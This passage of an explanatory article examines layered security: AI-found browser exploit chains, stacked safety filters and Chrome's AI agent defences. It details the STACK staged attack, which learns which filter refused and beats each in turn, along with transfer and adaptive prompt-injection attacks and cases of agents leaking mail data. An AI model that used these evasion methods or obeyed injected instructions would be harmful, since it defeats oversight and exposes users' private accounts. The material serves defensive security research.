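| FedCM, Chrome's sign-in feature | Code running outside the renderer sandbox |

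XBOW's chain needed three bugs. The additional one was the CacheStorage bug, which the model needed to get past address randomisation, as Carlini and colleagues' account of hard barriers predicts. The FedCM bug was a use-after-free, a type of bug that MiraclePtr is meant to prevent attackers from exploiting in privileged processes, but it did not stop this one.

The Safari chain let a hostile page, after a single visit, read data from other sites where the visitor was signed in, such as their email or bank. An attacker who wants somebody's email can do a lot of harm with that access and has no reason to pay for a sandbox escape. Apple fixed the flaws in June, and Google fixed those in the Chrome chain in October.

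Anthropic says the work took only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". It doesn't describe what people did at each stage, so outsiders can't check how much of each chain the model built alone. The Hacker News points out that the patches are easier to verify, since Apple and Google both credit Anthropic and Claude with particular fixes, which confirms that the bugs were real. XBOW gave a fuller account of its own division of labour, in which people made most of the important choices.

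### Finding bugs faster than people can fix them

Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders will eventually gain more from these models than attackers. They compare the models to fuzzers, which test programs automatically by feeding them random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but software makers now depend on them. A defender with a capable model can look for bugs before releasing the code, when attackers don't yet have it.

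Chrome offers some evidence that cheap labour can strengthen a hard barrier such as a sandbox. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic sent Google 62 flaws rated high or critical, including 13 sandbox escapes, and that Google had fixed all of them by Chrome 156. An attacker holding one of those escapes would have lost it, along with any chain that relied on it.

Most software makers have fewer people to handle the reports. In April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that, as of October, the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software in six months, and people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models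 found nothing more. Some candidates will turn out to be harmless or duplicates.

Anthropic checks reports by hand to avoid swamping the volunteers who maintain much of this software. In the April work, outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and Carlini and colleagues say they may eventually have to relax the human review. Reports to the Linux kernel's security team have already risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, according to Willy Tarreau, one of its maintainers (InfoQ, 2026). He says most of them are now correct, so the team can't ignore them.

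Models could also help defenders by writing fixes, if the fixes were good. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. The models seldom blocked every way of exploiting a bug without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen complex bugs. But a partial fix is especially risky when it is public, because it shows attackers which code to examine for the remaining routes.

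Chrome updates itself, but much other software doesn't, so even a correct fix can be slow to reach the machines that need it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project behind most of the firmware that starts up servers. Anthropic helped EDK II's developers patch the flaw in November and warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

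Removing code avoids some of these delays, because it also removes bugs that nobody has found yet. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which Claude examined 25 open-source programs to reduce the code that attackers can reach. The security researcher Halvar Flake said of the project, "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." Chrome's developers took that approach when they blocked renderers from using MSG_OOB. No matter how easily a model finds bugs in the code behind that option, an attacker can no longer exploit them from inside a renderer.

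## Learned filters in series: the STACK experiment

Companies whose models can write exploits also have to stop people from misusing those models, and they too defend in layers. Most of the layers are learned filters, which are trained models that classify text or actions as harmful or acceptable and block the harmful ones. The closest parallel in this field to a browser exploit chain is *STACK*, a 2025 paper by Ian McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI. They placed filters before and after a model and attacked the system with clearly dangerous requests. Three known attacks never got through, but an attack that defeated the layers one at a time succeeded on 71% of the requests.

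### Three layers that check the same text

A request to a guarded model usually passes through three layers. An input filter checks the request before the model receives it. The model itself may refuse, since it is trained to turn down harmful requests. If it answers, an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. Anthropic put a pipeline of this kind around Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI put one around GPT-5.

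Chrome's layers do different jobs, and neither of its sandboxes checks whether a web page is malicious. The layers around an AI model are all meant to separate harmful content from harmless content, and they work from text that the attacker wrote or influenced. The input filter and the model receive the same request, which also shapes the answer that reaches the output filter.

A wording that makes a dangerous request look innocent may therefore get past more than one layer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from image recognition, where attackers could fool a classifier and the detector guarding it at the same time.

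Filters also tend to be built in similar ways. Of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, one was proprietary. The developers of the other three had each taken the same type of small language model and trained it on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. A new attack may therefore be unlike anything that any of the three was trained on.

Some pipelines include a filter that checks the request and the answer together. McKenzie's team gave their output filter only the answer, because a wording that fooled the input filter might also fool a filter that saw the request.

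### From 0% to 71%

The filters protected Qwen3-14B, a model anyone can download and run. The team first tried existing safety filters and found that ordinary attacks beat most of them. Google's ShieldGemma did best. The team then had Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, classify the text with a few examples in its instructions. This worked better than ShieldGemma, even though Google had made ShieldGemma by training Gemma 2 further for the job.

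The main test set was ClearHarm, a collection of requests that a model can comply with only by giving information that could cause severe harm. This leaves little room for argument about whether a filter made a mistake. The team measured the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack got a harmful answer. An answer counted as harmful only if a separate grading model gave it the highest harmfulness score.

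All three existing attacks reworded the requests automatically. The strongest used persuasion techniques and had 40 tries at each request. All three had a 0% success rate on ClearHarm against the Gemma 2 pipeline. But the attacks were not designed to get past filters, and they did not adjust to the layer that was stopping them.

The staged attack targeted the layers one at a time. One request can contain separate parts, each meant for a different layer, and the pipeline revealed which layer had refused. The team could therefore work on one layer until requests got past it, keep the part that worked, and move on to the next. The total effort was the sum of the separate searches, as when someone guesses the two halves of a Wi-Fi router's PIN separately, rather than the product that an attacker would face without knowing which layer had refused. The searches took 507 hours on a high-end AI chip,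 which would cost about $1,500 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

The filters still did more than add to the attacker's computing time, because the parts of the request aimed at them sometimes made the model's answers less useful or took them off topic. The persuasion attack alone did better against the unprotected model than the staged attack did against the pipeline. A browser attacker can have similar trouble, since each exploit has to leave the program in a state that the next one can use.

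Some test conditions favoured the defence. The team set the filters to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate, and a looser setting would have let more attacks through. Other conditions favoured the attack. The filters were smaller than the model they guarded, and the output filter checked only finished answers. The team thinks a filter that checks an answer as the model writes it would be harder to beat with this method, although it might let the beginnings of harmful answers through.

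The team also attacked parts of the real pipelines around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 and found vulnerabilities in both.

### A wording tuned on someone else's filter

The team tuned a second version of the attack on a stand-in pipeline instead of the target. The stand-in used Qwen3 for its filters, with simpler instructions. When they used the tuned attack against the Gemma 2 pipeline, it succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests. The search took 15 chip-hours instead of 507.

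Different companies trained Qwen3 and Gemma 2, yet wording that fooled filters built on one often fooled filters built on the other, which is evidence that the two pipelines share a weakness. By contrast, an exploit for a bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, normally doesn't work on Firefox, which uses a different engine, unless the bug is in code that both browsers use.

The 33% result depended on some access to the target. To save time, the team chose its best candidates by checking them against the target's filters individually. An attacker without that access would have to try candidates against the whole pipeline and would need more tries to find good ones.

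### Hiding which layer refused

The team's main recommendation is to keep attackers from learning which layer stopped them. Claude Opus 4's programming interface disclosed this directly, and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5 from a series of requests. A company can have the model itself write the refusal when a filter blocks something, so that all refusals look alike. It can also run every request through all the stages, even after one has blocked it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one did. This uses more computing power on requests the company will refuse anyway.

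Browser makers can't hide this because attackers have their own copy of the browser, but a company that runs its model on its own servers controls what the attacker learns.

Hiding the layer would turn the attacker's sum back into a product, but the product is large only if the layers fail independently.

Hiding refusals does not stop an attacker who practises on stand-in filters. To make that harder, the team recommends keeping the real filters and any close variants private, and training them on private data or building them from an unpublished model so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

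### How often two filters miss the same thing

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often pairs of checks fail together. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. The checks that decided whether to allow each action were several language models and a list of 174 fixed rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text.

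| Pair of checks | Share each missed alone | Share both would miss if independent | Share both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

About half the dangerous actions that got past one Claude model also got past the other. Adding a third Claude model reduced the number of actions that every model missed only from 29 to 26. Judges from different companies did little better. A DeepSeek model's errors overlapped with the Claude models' errors about as much as the Claude models' errors overlapped with one another.

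The rules and the judge failed almost independently, probably because a pattern search and a language model make mistakes for different reasons. But adding a different method does not help much if that method is weak. One of the three sets of actions came from areas the rules did not cover, such as cloud computing, and the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in that set. Developers had also used many of the other actions to write or improve the rules, which makes the combined result look better than it should.

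Improving one layer can also leave the whole system no better. When Yang added a package of cloud rules, the rule layer missed about a fifth fewer actions. But the package caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught the extra actions it covered. Testing only the rules would have shown a clear improvement.

Nobody in this experiment was trying to get past the checks. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so the near-independence of the rules and the judge may not hold under attack.

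Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers who knew the defence. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that refuses relatively little. Without safeguards, their main attack succeeded 74% of the time. One safeguard, a separate model that checks requests and answers, cut this to 3%, while five of the other six made no measurable difference. The other six together let through 57% of attacks, and the best of them alone let through 65%. Separate measurements of the six had predicted 47%.

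The strong filter did worse against a different attacker, an AI model that rewrote its own requests. This attacker got past the filter 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Another filter, which looks for improbable text, blocked every request from one kind of attack and none from the main one. A filter's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack it faced.

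The safeguards' failures were correlated, mostly because some harmful requests were easier to get answered whichever safeguard was in place. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguards agreed on which requests got answered about as closely as any two safeguards did. These easy requests correspond to the awkward attacks in Littlewood and Strigini's model.

Stacked filters can also refuse harmless requests, whereas ordinary pages mostly still run inside stacked sandboxes. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their seven-layer stack 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and it refused 83, compared with 8 for the unprotected model. Of those 83 requests, 23 were ones that no safeguard had refused on its own. The interaction between layers caused these refusals, so testing each layer separately could not have predicted them.

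### Prompt injection and attackers who adapt

*STACK* tested attacks in which people ask a model for harmful information. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone targets the user by placing instructions for an AI system in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. An attacker might hide an instruction in an email for an assistant to forward the user's private messages when it summarises the inbox.

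Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against harmful requests, prompt injection or both. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with a fixed list of known attacks. The group used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and plenty of computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. For example, the attack success rate against a model trained to ignore injected instructions rose from 2% on a standard test to 96%.

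Three of the four filters in the study let more than 90% of the adaptive attacks through, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary workplace instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block legitimate instructions. The attackers saw the filter's confidence score after each try, which is even more useful than knowing which layer refused, and they would probably have done worse without it.

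The group tested the defences separately, so these rates don't show how much a second filter adds. But Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working when they combined several filters, and conclude that adding more does not solve the underlying problem. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human entrants in a competition with more than 500 participants together succeeded in all of them.

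Fixed tests can still show where filters are weak. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that operate a web browser for the user. Earlier tests had mostly used one-line injections, so they built 14,719 realistic web pages, some containing attacks and all containing harmless elements that resembled attacks. They tested more than 20 models as detectors, and even the most capable missed some attacks. Their own defence marks web content as untrusted, cleans it up, and then runs a trained detector on it. They report that it outperformed existing detectors on these pages, but the attacks were fixed in advance, so the result does not show how well it would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

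AI companies have published lower attack success rates for their own browser agents. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its safeguards, against an adaptive attacker with 100 tries in each test environment, and called that a "meaningful risk". For a later model, Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

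An attack with a low success rate on one try can have a high success rate over many. VentureBeat reported that a single try at attacking Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th try, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 tries would almost always include a success, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

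### Fewer successful tries, almost as many successful attackers

In September 2026 Anthropic published results from tests with an automated attacker in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a safety report that accompanies a new model). The attacker, built by the security company Gray Swan, had 200 tries in each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic ran the tests with and without its probes, safeguards that check what an agent's tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

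| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful tries without probes | Successful tries with probes | Scenarios beaten without probes | Scenarios beaten with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

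For Fable 5.1, the probes raised the average number of tries per success from about two to about eight. This made little difference to an attacker with 200 tries, who still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, but it matters much more when an attacker has only one try at each victim. If an attacker this strong sent the same malicious email to a thousand agents, these rates would mean about 570 successes without the probes and about 130 with them.

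The probes seem to have worked least well where the model was already strongest. They stopped about 80% of the attacks that would have beaten Opus 5, but only about 20% of those that would have beaten Sonnet 5. Attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 may also be hard for the probes to detect, which would be another case of two layers failing on the same inputs. Alternatively, the probes may work differently with each model.

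Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated tries make them easier to catch. When the agent operated a screen instead of writing code, 2 of 2,800 tries against Fable 5.1 succeeded, with or without the probes.

Anthropic's coding agent has a second safeguard, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic says that because one layer checks what comes in and the other what goes out, an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed". An attack does have to get past both, but the two layers could still tend to fail on the same attacks. The figures in the table measure only the probes, so they don't show whether the failures are independent. The two layers may be less alike than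 two judges of the same action, because one checks for an injected instruction and the other checks the action it leads to.

The same tests also show one layer weakening another. Fable 5.1 has a separate filter that hands requests related to hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and all the successes came from its responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

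### What filter stacks are good for

Most people who misuse a model won't spend 507 chip-hours on an attack. *STACK*'s pipeline stopped three published attacks completely, and OpenAI's filters blocked every undisguised request in the ExploitGym tests. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tried, still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Filters are also easy to add because the company doesn't have to change the model.

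Filters can also reveal an attack while it is in progress. A browser attacker can fail in private, but someone searching for a way past a hosted model's filters has to send the failed attempts to the company that runs it. The settings reported in *STACK* imply that its search against the input filter alone took at least 300,000 trial requests over 20 runs. If a company blocked most of these and suspended each account after 100 blocked requests, the search would use up thousands of accounts. Such a search may take little computing time and still be impractical against a company that is watching for it.

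The transfer attack avoids most of this monitoring because the attacker runs the search on their own machines and then needs only about 40 tries per request against the real pipeline. Monitoring therefore works best when combined with filters that differ from anything the attacker can practise on.

Companies can also combine filters that work in different ways. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed probes alongside other kinds of classifier for Anthropic's models. FAR.AI and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes attacked various versions of the system. Attacking the filters is a better test of whether they complement each other than comparing their designs. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested probes, including one that read Vicuna's internal activity instead of the text. It was good at telling ordinary harmful requests from harmless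 ones, but it blocked none of the requests that their main attack had tuned against it.

Prompt injection gives the defender less warning. An attacker can subscribe to the same agent as the victim, test malicious pages on their own account, and use only the one that works. The agent's provider might notice the testing, but the victim's filters check the finished attack only once. If they miss it, the damage depends on what the agent can do.

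## Chrome's AI agent: fixed limits and learned checks in one product

In Chrome, Google limits what an AI agent can do as well as filtering what it reads. In a mode called auto browse, Google's Gemini model operates the browser for the user. It opens pages, clicks and types, and it works where the user is already signed in. By October 2026 subscribers in India could use it on computers and Android phones to fill in forms or build a grocery order, as reported by Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

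Such an agent has to cross the boundaries that Site Isolation protects. To check someone into a hotel, it might read the booking in their email and type the details into the hotel's website. If text on the hotel's page can take over the agent, the attacker can reach the email without a V8 bug or a sandbox escape.

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, described a mix of "deterministic and probabilistic defenses" against this. A deterministic defence is a fixed rule in ordinary code, whose result the wording of a web page cannot change. A probabilistic defence depends on a model's judgement, which an attacker may be able to sway.

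### The planner and the injection classifier

A Gemini model called the planner reads the page and chooses the next action. Parker calls it "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it has to read untrusted text. Google trains it on known attacks and directs it to prioritize the user's instructions over anything on the page. An attacker has to write text that the planner follows despite these measures.

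A second model, the injection classifier, checks every page the agent sees while the planner is working. If it flags a page's content as an attempt to manipulate the agent, Chrome blocks actions based on it. The attacker's text therefore has to manipulate the planner and also get past the classifier. A single passage can do both because both models read it. Most of the learned filters in published tests have failed against attackers who adapted their wording. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag everything.

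Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. It advises designers to rely more on fixed safeguards that limit a system's actions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025).

### A reviewer that does not read the page

Google's next layer is a separate Gemini-based model called the User Alignment Critic. It approves or rejects each action the planner proposes, depending on whether the action serves the user's request. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. To get past the critic, an attacker has to make the planner propose a harmful action that looks like part of the task.

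That is difficult if the harmful action is out of place, such as a bank transfer during a search for recipes. It is easier if the attacker only needs the planner to type the wrong text into a form the task already uses. Parker does not list what the metadata contains. If it includes the text the planner proposes to type, an attacker who controls the planner also controls part of what the critic reads. If it leaves that text out, the critic can't check whether the planner is entering a booking number or a password.

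When the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback so the planner can try a different plan. This helps when the planner has made an ordinary mistake, but it also gives a hijacked planner another try and perhaps a hint. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

### Limits on sites

Chrome's third defence extends the idea behind Site Isolation to the agent. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists of websites. The agent may only read sites on the first list, but it may also click and type on sites on the second. A component that receives no web content decides whether each site the planner proposes is relevant to the task. Chrome can then withhold everything else from the model, including advertisements that a page loads from other sites, so that instructions in them can't hijack the planner.

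Ordinary code can enforce these lists, but choosing what goes on them takes judgement. Parker says a variant of the critic decides whether the agent can move to a new site. The critic and the site check therefore test for almost the same thing, and a request vague enough to make one fail may make the other fail too. An attacker can also use sites already on the lists or look for a bug in the code that enforces them.

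Chrome lets the agent open a web address that the model wrote only if the address is known and public, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Applying this rule takes no judgement about relevance, so text on a page can't override it. An attacker would need a bug, or a way to send data out without inventing an address.

Google's first version kept the full design's list of sites where the agent could act but left out the list of sites it could only read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with AI assistants in late January and early February 2026, as Google was rolling out auto browse. In Chrome, Gemini read the contents of a frame from a different site than the page around it. The missing read-only list may explain this, although the test frames were harmless and a relevance check might have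 allowed them anyway.

### Asking the user

Chrome's last barrier before some actions is the user, and what triggers the question varies:

- **Sensitive sites.** Chrome checks a fixed list, which includes banking and medical sites, before the agent opens a page.
- **Signing in.** Chrome asks before it uses a password from Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.
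- **Purchases, payments and messages.** The agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or have the user complete the step. Parker compares this check to Google's other safety classifiers, so a model probably decides which actions count.

An attacker can avoid the first two by choosing a site that isn't on the list and where the user is already signed in. To get past the third, the attacker needs an action the check doesn't recognise as consequential, or a user who agrees to it. The injected text can't click Chrome's own button, but it may affect what the user believes they are approving. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research that found people often miss or ignore warnings and become less careful when asked for permission frequently.

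Websites have confirmation screens too, but an agent may click those itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested whether injected text could get browser agents to grant access on a second site when the user had only asked them to read something. Many mail providers let the account holder give another application access to the mailbox, and an attacker who obtained that permission would not need the agent to copy any messages.

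### A hostile page and a mail account

Suppose a woman is signed in to her mail and asks Chrome's agent to summarise a hotel's reviews. An attacker has posted a review with hidden instructions telling the agent to find a password-reset code in her mail and enter it on another site. In a second case, she asks the agent to complete a hotel's check-in form using the booking in her mail, but the attacker controls the hotel's website. The table shows what has to go wrong for each attack to succeed under Google's full design.

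| Part of the design | Summarising reviews | Completing the check-in form |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Follows the hidden instructions | Follows the hidden instructions |
| Injection classifier | Misses them | Misses them |
| Limits on sites | Accept both her mail and the attacker's site as relevant to hotel reviews | Nothing, because the task needs both sites |
| Critic | Approves opening her mail and copying from it | Approves typing the wrong text into the right form |
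| User confirmation | She agrees, if Chrome asks | She agrees, if Chrome asks, and she is expecting to submit a form |

The first attack has to get past every part, but the parts give less protection than five independent layers would. A single passage has to both mislead the planner and get past the classifier. The site check and the critic both have to accept that reading mail helps to summarise reviews, a claim strange enough that both may reject it. The limit on reading may not have applied in the version Google launched, in which case the defence would have depended more on the critic.

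The limits on sites don't stop the second attack, because the user's request put the mail account and the hotel's site on the lists. The critic has to detect that the agent is typing a reset code where a booking number should go, and it may not have the information to do that.

An attacker can also avoid needing a second site by emailing the woman. If she asks the agent to summarise her inbox, the hostile email could contain an instruction to forward another message to the attacker. The agent would then read the data and send it out through the same mail account. Chrome's request for permission before sending a message would be the main obstacle after the critic.

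### Old attacks on the web, through an agent

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading another site's data. In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported that it had broken this separation in several browsers that have AI agents. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* does not name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. The results are evidence about this kind of product, but they can't be counted against Chrome.

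The company compares its attacks to two old ones, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, an attacker runs their own script as part of someone else's page. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the browser attaches the visitor's cookies. Web developers spent years building defences against both.

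Trail of Bits recreated the second kind by placing instructions in a document that the user asked the agent to summarise. The agent opened another service where the user was signed in, and the browser attached the cookies automatically. The agent then read the user's name and sent it out. The team also stole information from an Instagram account by sending its owner a direct message, the same route as the hostile email.

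Chrome's limits on sites directly address the first of these attacks, but not the Instagram one, where the hostile text and the private data are on the same site. They also do little against a third attack, in which a document made the agent give false answers, such as saying that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. That attack involves no action for the critic to review, so only the planner and the classifier could stop it.

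Trail of Bits found that blocking unusual addresses was not enough, because its team could hide data in ordinary search queries. Chrome's rule for model-written addresses would probably stop most made-up ones. Search queries are harder to handle, since the search engine is a public site and the agent has legitimate reasons to search.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) reports a benchmark of something close to the check-in attack. The researchers had agents handle private information on one imitation website and then visit another that contained injected instructions. When the first site was a mail account, Perplexity's Comet browser copied the private data to the second in 31 of 45 runs, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas did so in 12 of 15. The samples are small because the researchers had to run the commercial browsers by hand, and they did not test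 Chrome. They also tested these browsers only with instructions written by people, although instructions refined by an automated search worked better against the open-source agents.

Both groups propose fixed rules. Trail of Bits suggests letting the agent send requests only while everything it has read comes from one site. That would stop both mail attacks, but the agent could no longer fill in a check-in form using a booking from the user's mail. Google's lists are looser because Parker wants the agent to work across sites, such as by collecting ingredients from one and filling a shopping cart on another.

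Wang and colleagues instead label each piece of data with the site it came from, and ask the user before the agent writes it on a different site. When they built this into an open-source browser, the rate of unauthorised transfers fell to zero, and tasks took about 2% to 6% longer. But any transfer the user approves counts as authorised. In the check-in example, the user would get the same question whether the agent was about to type the booking number or the reset code, and she would have to spot the difference.

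### What people have found in Chrome's agent

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried a simple injection on Chrome's agent, which refused it. They did not look for a better one. They concluded that an attacker with a working injection could use the agent to steal data across sites or take actions on them. They reported this to Google, which acknowledged it.

In August 2026 the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five agents, including Gemini, at the Black Hat conference. Callahan reported for the news site Forkast that hidden instructions in a page were enough, without any click from the user. One working demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed or how many of Chrome's layers it would defeat.

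Other attacks avoid the learned checks by exploiting the software around the model. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) describes a bug in the panel where Gemini runs. A browser extension with only basic permissions could insert a script there, then turn on the camera and microphone or look through local files. Google fixed the bug in January. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that hostile extensions could also manipulate the agents in Chrome and several other browsers. Both attacks require the victim to install the extension first.

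Google has also fixed bugs in the agent's own code. In its release notes, Google uses "Actor" for the part that carries out actions and "Glic" for Gemini in Chrome. The table draws on Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13896* (2026), INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17700* (2026), and Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-84331* and *CVE-2026-87443*.

| Vulnerability | Part | What an attacker could do | Access the attacker needed | Fixed in |
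|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-13896 | Glic | Get around limits on navigation | A hostile page | Chrome 150 |
| CVE-2026-17700 | Actor | Read data from other sites | A compromised renderer | Chrome 151 |
| CVE-2026-84331 | Actor | Bypass the rules that separate origins | A compromised renderer | Chrome 152 |
| CVE-2026-87443 | Actor | Obtain sensitive information | A hostile page | Chrome 153 |

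The two vulnerabilities that start from a compromised renderer matter most for the older layers, because the agent's code let an attacker bypass Site Isolation. No classifier or critic would have helped, because the attacker could send malformed input to the agent's code instead of persuading a model. Google found CVE-2026-17700 itself and rated it high severity.

In December 2025 Google offered up to $20,000 for breaking the agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News lists three kinds of qualifying attack: making the agent take a harmful action without confirmation, stealing data without giving the user a real chance to refuse, and bypassing a defence that should have stopped the attack. Google cut many of its Chrome rewards the following spring, so the amount may have changed. Its separate bounty for AI products offers up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek.

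Those sums are less than a tenth of the $250,000 that Google pays for a full chain, even though an attacker who hijacks the agent could reach some of the same mail and accounts. Like Google's other prices, these rewards are a poor measure of how hard each attack is.

### What nobody has measured in public

Google tests the agent with automated attacks. Its researchers write the first attacks, and language models generate variations. The team tracks the attack success rate whenever it changes the defences, but Parker gives no figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often an attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the critic, which determines how much the critic adds.

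A useful test would let an adaptive attacker work against the whole system, then repeat the attack with one defence switched off at a time. It would need to include tasks such as the hotel check-in, where the limits on sites allow everything the attacker needs. It should also give the attacker an ordinary account to practise on. Chrome shows users a log of the agent's steps, and an attacker could use their own log to see how far each attempt got. *STACK*'s staged attack relied on similar feedback.

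The tests would also need human participants. Google has not published how often users approve harmful requests or how many harmless tasks Chrome interrupts. Parker says the team will adjust the limits on sites to reduce "unnecessary friction", but each adjustment that lets an agent finish more legitimate tasks may also let a hijacked agent do more.
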